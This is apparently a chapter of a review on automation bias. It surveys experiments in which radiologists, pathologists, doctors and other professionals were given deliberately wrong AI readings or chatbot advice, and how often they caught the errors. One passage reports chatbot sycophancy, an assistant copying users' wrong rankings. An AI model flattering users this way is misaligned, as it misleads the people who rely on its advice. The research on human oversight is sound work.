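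The fourth experiment recruited members of the public instead of students and used a newer model, GPT-5. With feedback, the assistant persuaded 90% of participants on the final question after four right answers, and 55% after two right and two wrong. Across both groups, it persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had any track record. People who already trust a system this much probably need to see its failures more than its successes.

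### Planting failures at work

Nobody in these experiments was a professional doing their own job. The Berlin participants were engineering students who had spent a few hours learning an invented system, and the chatbot experiments used students and members of the public. Professionals would know more about the work, which should make errors easier to spot. But an accountant who has used a tool successfully for two years may lose less trust in it after seeing it fail than a student who started using it that morning.

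The tools in these studies also failed much more often than many working systems do. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the Berlin aid missed a fifth of the faults during training. Trainees who practise on material that is half wrong may expect far too many errors from a tool at work that is wrong once in a hundred outputs. Trainers could begin with frequent errors, so that people learn what errors look like, and then reduce them to a realistic rate.

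The Berlin papers don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't tell whether seeing a failure made them reject more good advice. An employer can check for this by mixing planted errors with correct outputs and scoring staff on both, as breast-screening programmes do when they test readers on scans with known answers.

Employers would also have to decide how often to repeat the training. The longest Berlin sessions lasted about two hours, so they don't show whether staff need new planted errors every month or every year. An employer could find out by occasionally planting an error in ordinary work and recording who catches it, as long as someone removes the error before anyone acts on it.

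## Radiologists and pathologists given wrong AI readings

Radiologists train for years to read scans, and many now use software that marks suspicious areas or suggests a rating. Researchers have tested what happens when such software gives wrong answers to radiologists or to pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Unlike most of the experiments on planted failures, these involve professionals doing something close to their own job.

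### How image readers find out whether they were right

Radiologists in Britain finish medical school, spend two years as junior doctors and then train for about five years. *Radiology AI training and assessment* (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, 2025) describes how trainees report large numbers of ordinary X-rays, sit a three-part exam and, in some places, pass a local test before they can issue provisional reports at night. Consultants check trainees' reports until the trainees qualify to work alone. This feedback can come quickly, but it is only another person's opinion of the same image.

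Biopsies provide better feedback, but mostly on patients who are called back. When someone reading screening mammograms (breast X-rays) calls a woman back, she has more tests, and a pathologist may examine a sample of the tissue. A woman whose mammogram looks normal goes home without further tests. If she has cancer, it may not be found until she notices a lump a year later or has her next screening, which in Britain is three years away. The person who read the first mammogram may hear about it very late or not at all.

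Cancers are also rare. *Look how far we have come*, a review of training for mammogram readers, puts the rate in rich countries at about 8 to 15 per 1,000 women screened. A reader who meets the British minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year therefore sees about 40 to 75 cancers. Audits can take several years to collect enough cases to judge one reader's performance.

This is case C in Hogarth's scheme, where people learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. If an AI marks healthy tissue and the reader calls the woman back, further tests expose the mistake. If the AI leaves a cancer unmarked and the reader agrees, both errors stay hidden, perhaps for years. Readers therefore have many more chances to learn about false marks than about missing ones.

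Pathologists have a different problem, because other doctors often treat their diagnosis as the truth. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues point out in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) that pathologists can judge precancerous changes in the larynx only by how the tissue looks, and that they often disagree with each other. A wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed unless a colleague reviews the slide or the disease gets worse.

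### Test sets with known answers

In Britain, readers get some of the missing feedback from PERFORMS, a compulsory scheme for everyone who reads mammograms in the national screening programme. Twice a year, they receive a set of 60 difficult cases with far more cancers than they see in ordinary work. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes how readers review the cases at their usual workplace, mark anything suspicious and rate it from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant). The organisers know the answers from biopsies or, for healthy women, from normal results three years later. They then send readers their results, so readers can learn about a cancer they missed without a patient having to return with one.

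Performance on the test sets is related to performance at work. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (2019), Chen, James and colleagues matched the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening records. Readers who found many cancers at work scored higher on PERFORMS than readers who found few cancers and called back many healthy women.

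Experience also matters on these sets. Chen (2016) reported that 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 more experienced readers found 86% (*How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*).

The organisers can also aim feedback at a particular mistake. In October 2021 they offered an optional case set on features that look suspicious but don't need further tests. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, compared 317 readers' results on the ordinary sets before and after it. The readers called back significantly fewer women afterwards. Something else may have caused the drop, and calling back fewer women is an improvement only if readers still find the cancers.

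PERFORMS gives people practice at reading mammograms but not at checking AI. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing the ability to check AI in the British radiology exam by giving candidates some X-rays with an incorrect AI reading.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what appeared to be a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions themselves. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Categories 1 and 2 mean normal or harmless, 3 means uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer.

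The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Average number correct out of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
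| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

When the AI was right, the three groups did about equally well. A hospital that looked only at those cases would see little difference between a radiologist with five months of practice and one with ten years. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced group read more than twice as many cases correctly as the inexperienced group, but still fewer than half. The two less experienced groups, whose experience differed by eight months, performed similarly.

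These percentages may understate how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose a different wrong category would count as incorrect. All three groups also departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, which is about the same rate at which the inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong ones.

Confidence may partly explain why experience helped. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. If they believed that, following the AI made sense. Beginners who defer to a better reader will often do better than they would alone, but a hospital can't count on them to catch that reader's mistakes.

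In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) explains why these figures don't describe what happens in a clinic. The AI was simulated, no patient's health depended on the answers, and the AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than the systems hospitals use.

The high error rate exaggerates the total harm, but not necessarily how readily a radiologist follows any one wrong suggestion. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion every three or four cases has more chances to become suspicious than someone who sees one every hundred cases.

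A bigger weakness is that the radiologists never read the same mammograms without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. If those cases were unusually hard, the AI caused only part of the drop. Difficulty alone seems unlikely to have taken the inexperienced group from 80% to 20%, but it could matter more for the very experienced group, which had only five members.

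People may also follow wrong advice regardless of its source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial AI system and real mistakes it had made. Its ten readers came from the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes, then read the same cases with AI six weeks later. The AI scored each suspicious area from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

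The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. It had left 14 cancers unmarked and put marks on 14 cases without cancer.

| Cases | Readers correct without AI (median) | Readers correct with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the AI did not mark | 71% | 39% |
| Cases without cancer that the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

When using the AI, these experienced readers missed many cancers that they could find without it. They had seen every case before, which should have helped them if it had any effect. These were omission errors, like those of Skitka's students, who missed events that their aid did not flag.

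The eye-tracking data offer a partial explanation. On the unmarked cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. But the 6% drop in fixations is small compared with the number of extra cancers they missed. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as some of the Berlin students looked at the right gauge without taking in the reading.

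Readers did better on the false marks with the AI than without it. This fits the feedback they get at work, where they regularly learn that a suspicious finding was harmless but seldom hear about a cancer they missed. They had little experience with AI, so they must have learned to handle false marks mainly from reading mammograms.

The AI's scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three AI marks, the highest scoring 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. A reader can take a low score as a sign that an alarming-looking area probably isn't cancer, but an unmarked area has no score to indicate doubt.

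### Pathologists who overlooked a warning

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues asked eight French pathologists to diagnose 115 slides of larynx tissue, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI showed a diagnosis, a confidence score and a coloured map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis. The pathologists found 88.8% of the invasive cancers with the AI and 82.7% without it.

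However, the AI missed six of the 39 cancers. All eight pathologists saw each slide, so between them they had 48 chances to correct it. They did so 29 times, or about 60% of the time. When the AI correctly identified a cancer, they wrongly overruled it about 6% of the time.

The AI and the pathologist both missed the cancer in 19 readings. Working alone, the pathologist had found it in five of these cases and missed it in the other 14.

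The AI displayed a low confidence score next to its diagnosis for each of the six missed cancers, so none was strictly a confident AI error. The less experienced pathologists followed the AI anyway, although everyone had received a video tutorial and a written guide. Two of them accepted diagnoses of harmless or mildly abnormal tissue. Two specialists in head and neck disease also missed cancers, but they chose high-grade dysplasia, a severe precancerous change, which is a less dangerous mistake.

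The pathologists did better when the AI erred in the other direction. It mistook three cases of high-grade dysplasia for cancer, two with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. The missed cancers were hard to recognise because the tissue was crushed, cut at an awkward angle or normal at the surface above the tumour. A clear sign of the error on the slide may have mattered more than the AI's apparent confidence, though three slides are too few to settle this.

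*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a smaller effect on a different task. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but its wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to worsen the effect on accuracy. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

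### The right category and the wrong next step

A radiologist can interpret a case correctly and still follow the AI when deciding what to do about it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, looked for this among 20 radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty. The residents read written descriptions of images from 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, they chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine yearly mammogram.

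Every resident saw each case once, with either a sensible estimate or one at least 33 percentage points away from it. The senior residents, in their fourth or fifth year, had all completed dedicated training in breast imaging.

| Residents | Correct next step when the AI was right | Correct next step when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

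When the AI was wrong, the residents chose the correct category in 93 of 150 judgements. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they still chose the next step that fitted the AI's wrong estimate. For example, a resident might recognise a likely cancer but recommend another scan in a few months because the AI rated the risk as low.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues concluded that trainees often judge the findings independently and then hand the decision over to the AI. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each resident gave only one answer per case, so we don't know what they would have recommended without the AI. The paper also reports that choosing the wrong category but the right next step was much rarer (4.3%) than the reverse. If its totals are correct, it must have been more common, because residents chose the right next step 101 times and the right category only 93 times.

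The difference between junior and senior residents is much clearer. In cancer cases, a wrong AI estimate reduced the juniors' share of correct next steps from 92% to 48%, while the seniors did no worse. The seniors had both more years of training and the dedicated breast training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But the juniors clearly lacked some of the necessary knowledge, since they put only 44% of the cancers in the right category even with a correct AI estimate.

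The seniors also had an easier task than Dratsch's radiologists. A written description already lists the important findings, so a resident who knows what they mean can check the AI's estimate quickly. Someone looking at a mammogram has to find and interpret them first.

### Does experience protect readers?

In a 2024 study of 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, however, Feiyang Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how much AI helped or hurt a radiologist's performance. Weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more, either. Wrong AI predictions made radiologists' performance worse overall.

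This result may be compatible with Dratsch's, because Yu's group studied the overall effect of AI, while Dratsch's group studied what happened when the AI was wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on finding collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers benefited most from AI, and contrasts it with Dratsch's finding that inexperienced readers were the most easily misled. If junior readers gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice, the two effects could cancel out. Years of experience would then be a poor predictor of whether AI helps a reader overall, even though they predict who catches its mistakes.

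Later results suggest that experience with the specific task helps, but not against every kind of error. Senior residents with breast training almost completely resisted wrong risk estimates, and specialists in head and neck disease made less dangerous mistakes than their colleagues. Yet the readers in Taib's study, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still missed most of the cancers that the AI left unmarked. They had far more practice at finding cancers than at noticing when an AI had failed to mark one.

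Recording an answer before seeing the AI's may help people at any career stage. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues had ten residents rate 223 breasts alone, then reconsider their ratings four weeks later with a commercial AI. The residents could see their original answers and changed the category in only 9.7% of readings. They identified 72.0% of the cases that two experts judged suspicious when working alone, and 82.3% with the AI. No group reconsidered without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The experiment also doesn't show whether seeing the AI's answer first would have made the residents easier to mislead.

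### Colonoscopy when the AI is off

Experienced people could also lose some of their skill by working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

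Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that about one patient in 17 might have had an adenoma that went unnoticed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Sánchez, who found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss in medicine, calls the finding an early signal. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups could have differed. For instance, once a centre has AI, the patients who have a colonoscopy without it may not be typical. Seasonal changes or other trends could also have affected the results, and a study this short can't show whether a loss would last.

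Even if the drop was real, the doctors may have become less watchful after getting used to the highlights, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. If they had only become less watchful, reminding doctors that the AI is off might help more than retraining them.

AI improves detection while it is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, with 685 and 1,058 patients, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%, respectively. A hospital that always uses AI may therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors get worse at finding them without it. But noticing an adenoma that the AI has failed to highlight takes the same watchfulness as working without AI. Sánchez suggests that hospitals could regularly measure how well their doctors perform without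 AI, though nobody yet knows how often this would be needed.

### Why screening with AI still finds more cancers

The largest trial, Sweden's MASAI, found that AI improved breast screening, although the experiments with wrong readings might suggest that it makes screening worse. In the trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

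| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% fewer mammograms to read. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI group did not do worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

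Both sets of results can be true because the experiments contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does. Taib and colleagues found that, on ten PERFORMS sets, a commercial AI identified about 89% of breasts with cancer and the average reader about 87.5%. As a rough calculation, suppose the AI marks 890 out of 1,000 cancers and readers respond to the 110 unmarked ones as they did in the eye-tracking experiment.

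| | Cancers | Found by readers alone | Found by readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI | 890 | 797 | At least 832 needed to break even |
| Not marked by the AI | 110 | 78 | 43 |
| Total | 1,000 | 875 | 875 |

Readers miss 35 cancers they would have found alone, because the AI didn't mark them. Working alone, they would have missed 93 of the cancers that it did mark. If the marks help them find more than 35 of those 93, they find more cancers overall. These figures come from difficult test cases, so they don't predict results in real screening. But they show how readers, like Skitka's students, could be easy to mislead and still do better with a good aid than without one.

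The same change in attention may cause both the benefit and the harm. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) described another eye-tracking study in which AI helped radiologists detect cancers and spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. This helps if the AI marks the right places, but if it misses a cancer, its marks may draw attention away from that cancer.

Large studies also suggest that AI can find cancers that people miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI identified 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared later, while the first human reader identified 43.7%. It flagged a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than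 the reader's 95.2%.

Sánchez suggests another reason why AI helps in screening. A mark points to one place, which a radiologist can check quickly, while Dratsch's system gave a complete rating, which takes about as much work to check as to produce. No trial has tested this explanation, and it applies only when the AI marks something. To check an unmarked image, the radiologist has to search all of it.

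MASAI's good results therefore don't show that radiologists are good at catching AI errors, because the AI group would also have done well if the radiologists had followed an accurate AI almost every time. Their ability to catch errors would matter much more if the AI got worse. In the example above, the marks have to raise detection of the marked cancers by about 4 percentage points to make up for the unmarked ones. If the AI failed to mark 25% of cancers, the marks would have to raise detection by about 11 points, which is slightly more than the share of cancers readers miss on their own.

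Such a change could follow an update to the AI or to the mammography machine. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites, the new mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to adjust the system's threshold. In an editorial on the eye-tracking experiment that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers might not notice a drop in performance if they were used to a good system. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases typical of its own patients. Without such tests, the first clear sign of a problem could be a rise in cancers diagnosed between screenings, a year or more later.

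## Doctors and other professionals checking chatbot advice

A radiologist can search an image for a cancer that the software missed, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis has to judge whether a paragraph of reasoning fits the patient. AI-literacy training is meant to help with this by teaching people what chatbots can do, how to write good prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

Such a course mainly teaches how AI fails. A checker also needs to know the subject, such as which symptoms rule out a diagnosis, and to have a habit of checking. People can have one of these without the others. An excellent cardiologist may not know that chatbots invent facts, and someone who teaches courses on chatbots' mistakes may still approve a summary without reading it when busy.

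### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The trial's entry rules required hands-on practice in both prompting and evaluation (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*).

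Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases. They intended the errors to be subtle but within a trained doctor's ability to spot. The other half saw unaltered recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

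The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against them, chose a top diagnosis, and suggested up to three next steps. They earned points for each part, with partial credit for reasonable answers that were not the best. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received flawed advice.

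| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the three flawed cases was about 28 points.

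The scores don't measure how often doctors caught the flawed advice, because some never read it and others may have rejected it without finding the right diagnosis. With only 22 doctors in each group, the trial was also too small to show reliably whether experience protected doctors from being misled.

The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice after training. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, and untrained doctors might have lost far more points or just as many.

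The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's announcement of a talk, describes the comparison group as unassisted. Without an unassisted group, the trial cannot distinguish between two ways flawed advice can lower a score, by leading a doctor to abandon the right diagnosis or by failing to provide the help that good advice would have given.

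Access to a chatbot can substantially raise doctors' diagnostic scores. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a companion trial of 60 doctors with AI-literacy training, found that those with ChatGPT scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. KAUST credits the improvement to the training, but both groups had taken it and only one had ChatGPT. The two trials used different cases, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, a doctor who spotted and ignored every flawed recommendation could have scored well below a colleague who received good advice.

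### Does AI-literacy training help?

Other research on AI-literacy training gives mixed results. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sixty people ranked items by their value for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in how to prompt the AI.

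After the training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often, so its advice improved. But the advice still contained errors from the conversation. The participants had learned to get better answers, which is useful but different from learning to catch bad ones. Everyone received some version of the training, so practice could also explain part of the improvement.

Lessons for school students have also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a lesson that improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It cites a 2025 paper, co-written by Aru, in which a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. These findings are compatible because students can learn to ask better questions and still believe wrong answers.

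Training may also have to teach people to recognise when a chatbot has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, medical students made diagnoses first without AI and then with it. AI raised the accuracy of 65 of the 185 students and lowered that of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them.

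The Pakistani team has since tried telling doctors which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings were the average of three other AI models' assessments.

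Doctors given these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals indicated doubt where a confident error would show none. They make advice easier to check but don't necessarily improve doctors' own ability to check it, and they could mislead doctors when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Right answers that doctors gave up

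Researchers can directly measure whether advice misleads people by recording their answers before and after they see it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw an answer from an AI system that searches and cites medical sources, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their own answer.

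The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (65%).

Whether they kept it depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
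| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On questions that three doctors rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 66% of the time otherwise. But apparent support was an imperfect cue, and doctors were easily misled when it was wrong.

Checking a chatbot's sources may not be enough to catch its errors. Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug dose for a child and cites a guideline that recommends that dose for adults. Someone who only confirms that the number appears in the guideline will feel more certain of a wrong answer. To catch the error, the checker has to know that children need a different dose.

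The citations may not have caused the whole difference. Chanda and colleagues did not assign them at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more plausible even without it. Doctors who already believed an answer may also have been more likely to see support for it.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on kidney cases and found less harm. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% without it. The AI rarely led them to change a right answer to a wrong one, but the cases were hard, so they had relatively few right answers to begin with. The AI alone scored 77.1%, which suggests that the clinicians rejected a good deal of its correct advice.

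### Experts checking an AI judge

Errors in judging teaching are harder to establish than errors in medicine because teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether people with teaching experience could spot bad judgements by an AI that scores teaching videos. The 12 participants, whom the researchers call experts, came from universities in Taiwan and all had at least an undergraduate degree.

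They first scored 12 videos alone, on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI's score from 1 to 5 for each quality, with its reasons, then rated how far they agreed with it and could revise their own score. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but didn't tell them that some scores were deliberately wrong.

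The analysis covered 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score. The experts caught 44% of the errors, where a catch means they rated their agreement with the score as one or two out of five. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. At those rates, experts checking 1,000 scores of which 50 were wrong would catch 22 errors, miss 28 and raise 95 false alarms.

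The experts caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI praised a video too much, and 40% of the false negatives, where it criticised one too much. There were only nine false positives and 17 false negatives, so the difference may just reflect which errors the researchers happened to plant. Bigger errors were only somewhat easier to catch. When the planted score was off by four points, the full width of the scale, the experts caught it 55% of the time.

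A careful viewer could also find these errors without outside knowledge, because the researchers had removed those that required it. But one biology video contained a real mistake that did require such knowledge to catch. It placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it actually happens beforehand. The AI noticed, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

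### Noticing an error and acting on it

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that detecting an error does not necessarily mean an expert will revise their score.

The experts had already given their own scores, so those who thought the AI was wrong had a good reason not to change them. But an expert who ignored the AI would have left the same score as one who examined its reasons and rejected them, so an employer who looks only at final decisions can't tell the two apart.

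Noticing an error and acting on it require different things. A doctor may suspect that a chatbot's diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one. Similarly, most of Casner's pilots noticed their faulty heading indicator, but many could not work out what was wrong. Even a doctor who knows the right diagnosis may follow the chatbot when choosing a treatment, as some radiology residents did with its risk estimates. Others may let an error pass because challenging it could cause a delay or an argument with a manager.

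A person can also avoid an error without noticing it, by never reading the AI's advice. Some doctors in the Pakistani trial may have done this. Employers who test their staff could therefore ask them separately whether they doubted the output, what they thought was wrong with it and what they decided to do.

### Experts and novices using an AI agent

A person working with an AI agent can check each step as it happens or wait for the finished product. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals working with the same agent. They were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. The researchers classed eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on how the participants rated their own data-science experience and skills.

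Participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. They were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to create a substitute label. The agent tended to do this in a way that made the model meaningless. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as a likely leaver, then train a model to predict that label from working hours. The model would predict the label correctly almost every time, but its predictions would give no information about who actually leaves.

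The researchers scored each result for completeness and validity (whether the analysis was sound). They also coded how each person planned, carried out and reviewed the work. The table shows the most contrasting approaches at each stage.

| Approach | People | Experts among them | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: pasted the task into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
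| Planning: explored the data and broke up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |
| Building: left the method to the agent | 13 | 3 | 68% | 52% |
| Building: steered the method themselves | 6 | 5 | 27% | 62% |
| Reviewing: looked over the surface | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Reviewing: criticised the work and gave directions | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

The experts worked carefully but slowly, and only two of the eight produced a fully working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. The experts understood their work better, averaging 51% on questions about it, compared with 22% for novices. Their results were also somewhat more valid (59% compared with 50%), but in such a small group that difference could easily be due to chance.

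The task was based on a real assessment that gave candidates several days, so the 30-minute limit may exaggerate the disadvantage of working carefully. With more time, the experts might have finished and produced sounder results. But many people use AI under time pressure, and a manager who sees only a finished-looking document would probably prefer the novices' work.

Expertise did not reliably protect people from the hidden flaw. Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of the models had the flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it, including four experts. Two novices asked the AI to check the work, one by having agents criticise each other and the other by asking whether the work met all the requirements. Both produced complete analyses but still missed the flaw.

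Experts' knowledge also helped only when they used it. Three experts scored zero for understanding after leaving most of the work to the agent. One of them gave the work to three subagents, didn't look at their intermediate output, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

Participants then reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. Most of the planted mistakes that could be found by reading the text were caught by more than half of the participants. But nobody caught a mistake that required comparing the text with a number. The analysis discussed what a negative correlation would mean, although the actual correlation was about −0.005, which is practically zero.

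Asking people how carefully they check may not reveal much. Before the task, participants described how involved they usually were when working with AI. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved during the task than they had said, and none was more involved. Some attributed the difference to the unfamiliar task, but novices most need to check when the work is unfamiliar.

### Knowledge and habit

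These studies of professionals measured different parts of what a checker needs:

| Participants | Knowledge of the subject | Knowledge of how AI fails | Habit of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Pakistan | All were doctors, with no comparison by skill | All had taken the course, with no untrained group | Whether they consulted ChatGPT, but not how they checked it |
| Dermatology doctors | Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | Not measured | Not measured, since everyone had to assess the citations |
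| People scoring teaching videos | Scores given without AI | Not measured, though everyone received a warning | Not measured, since everyone had to assess the AI's scores |
| Technology professionals | Self-rated skill and experience | Not measured separately | Observed in recordings and logs |

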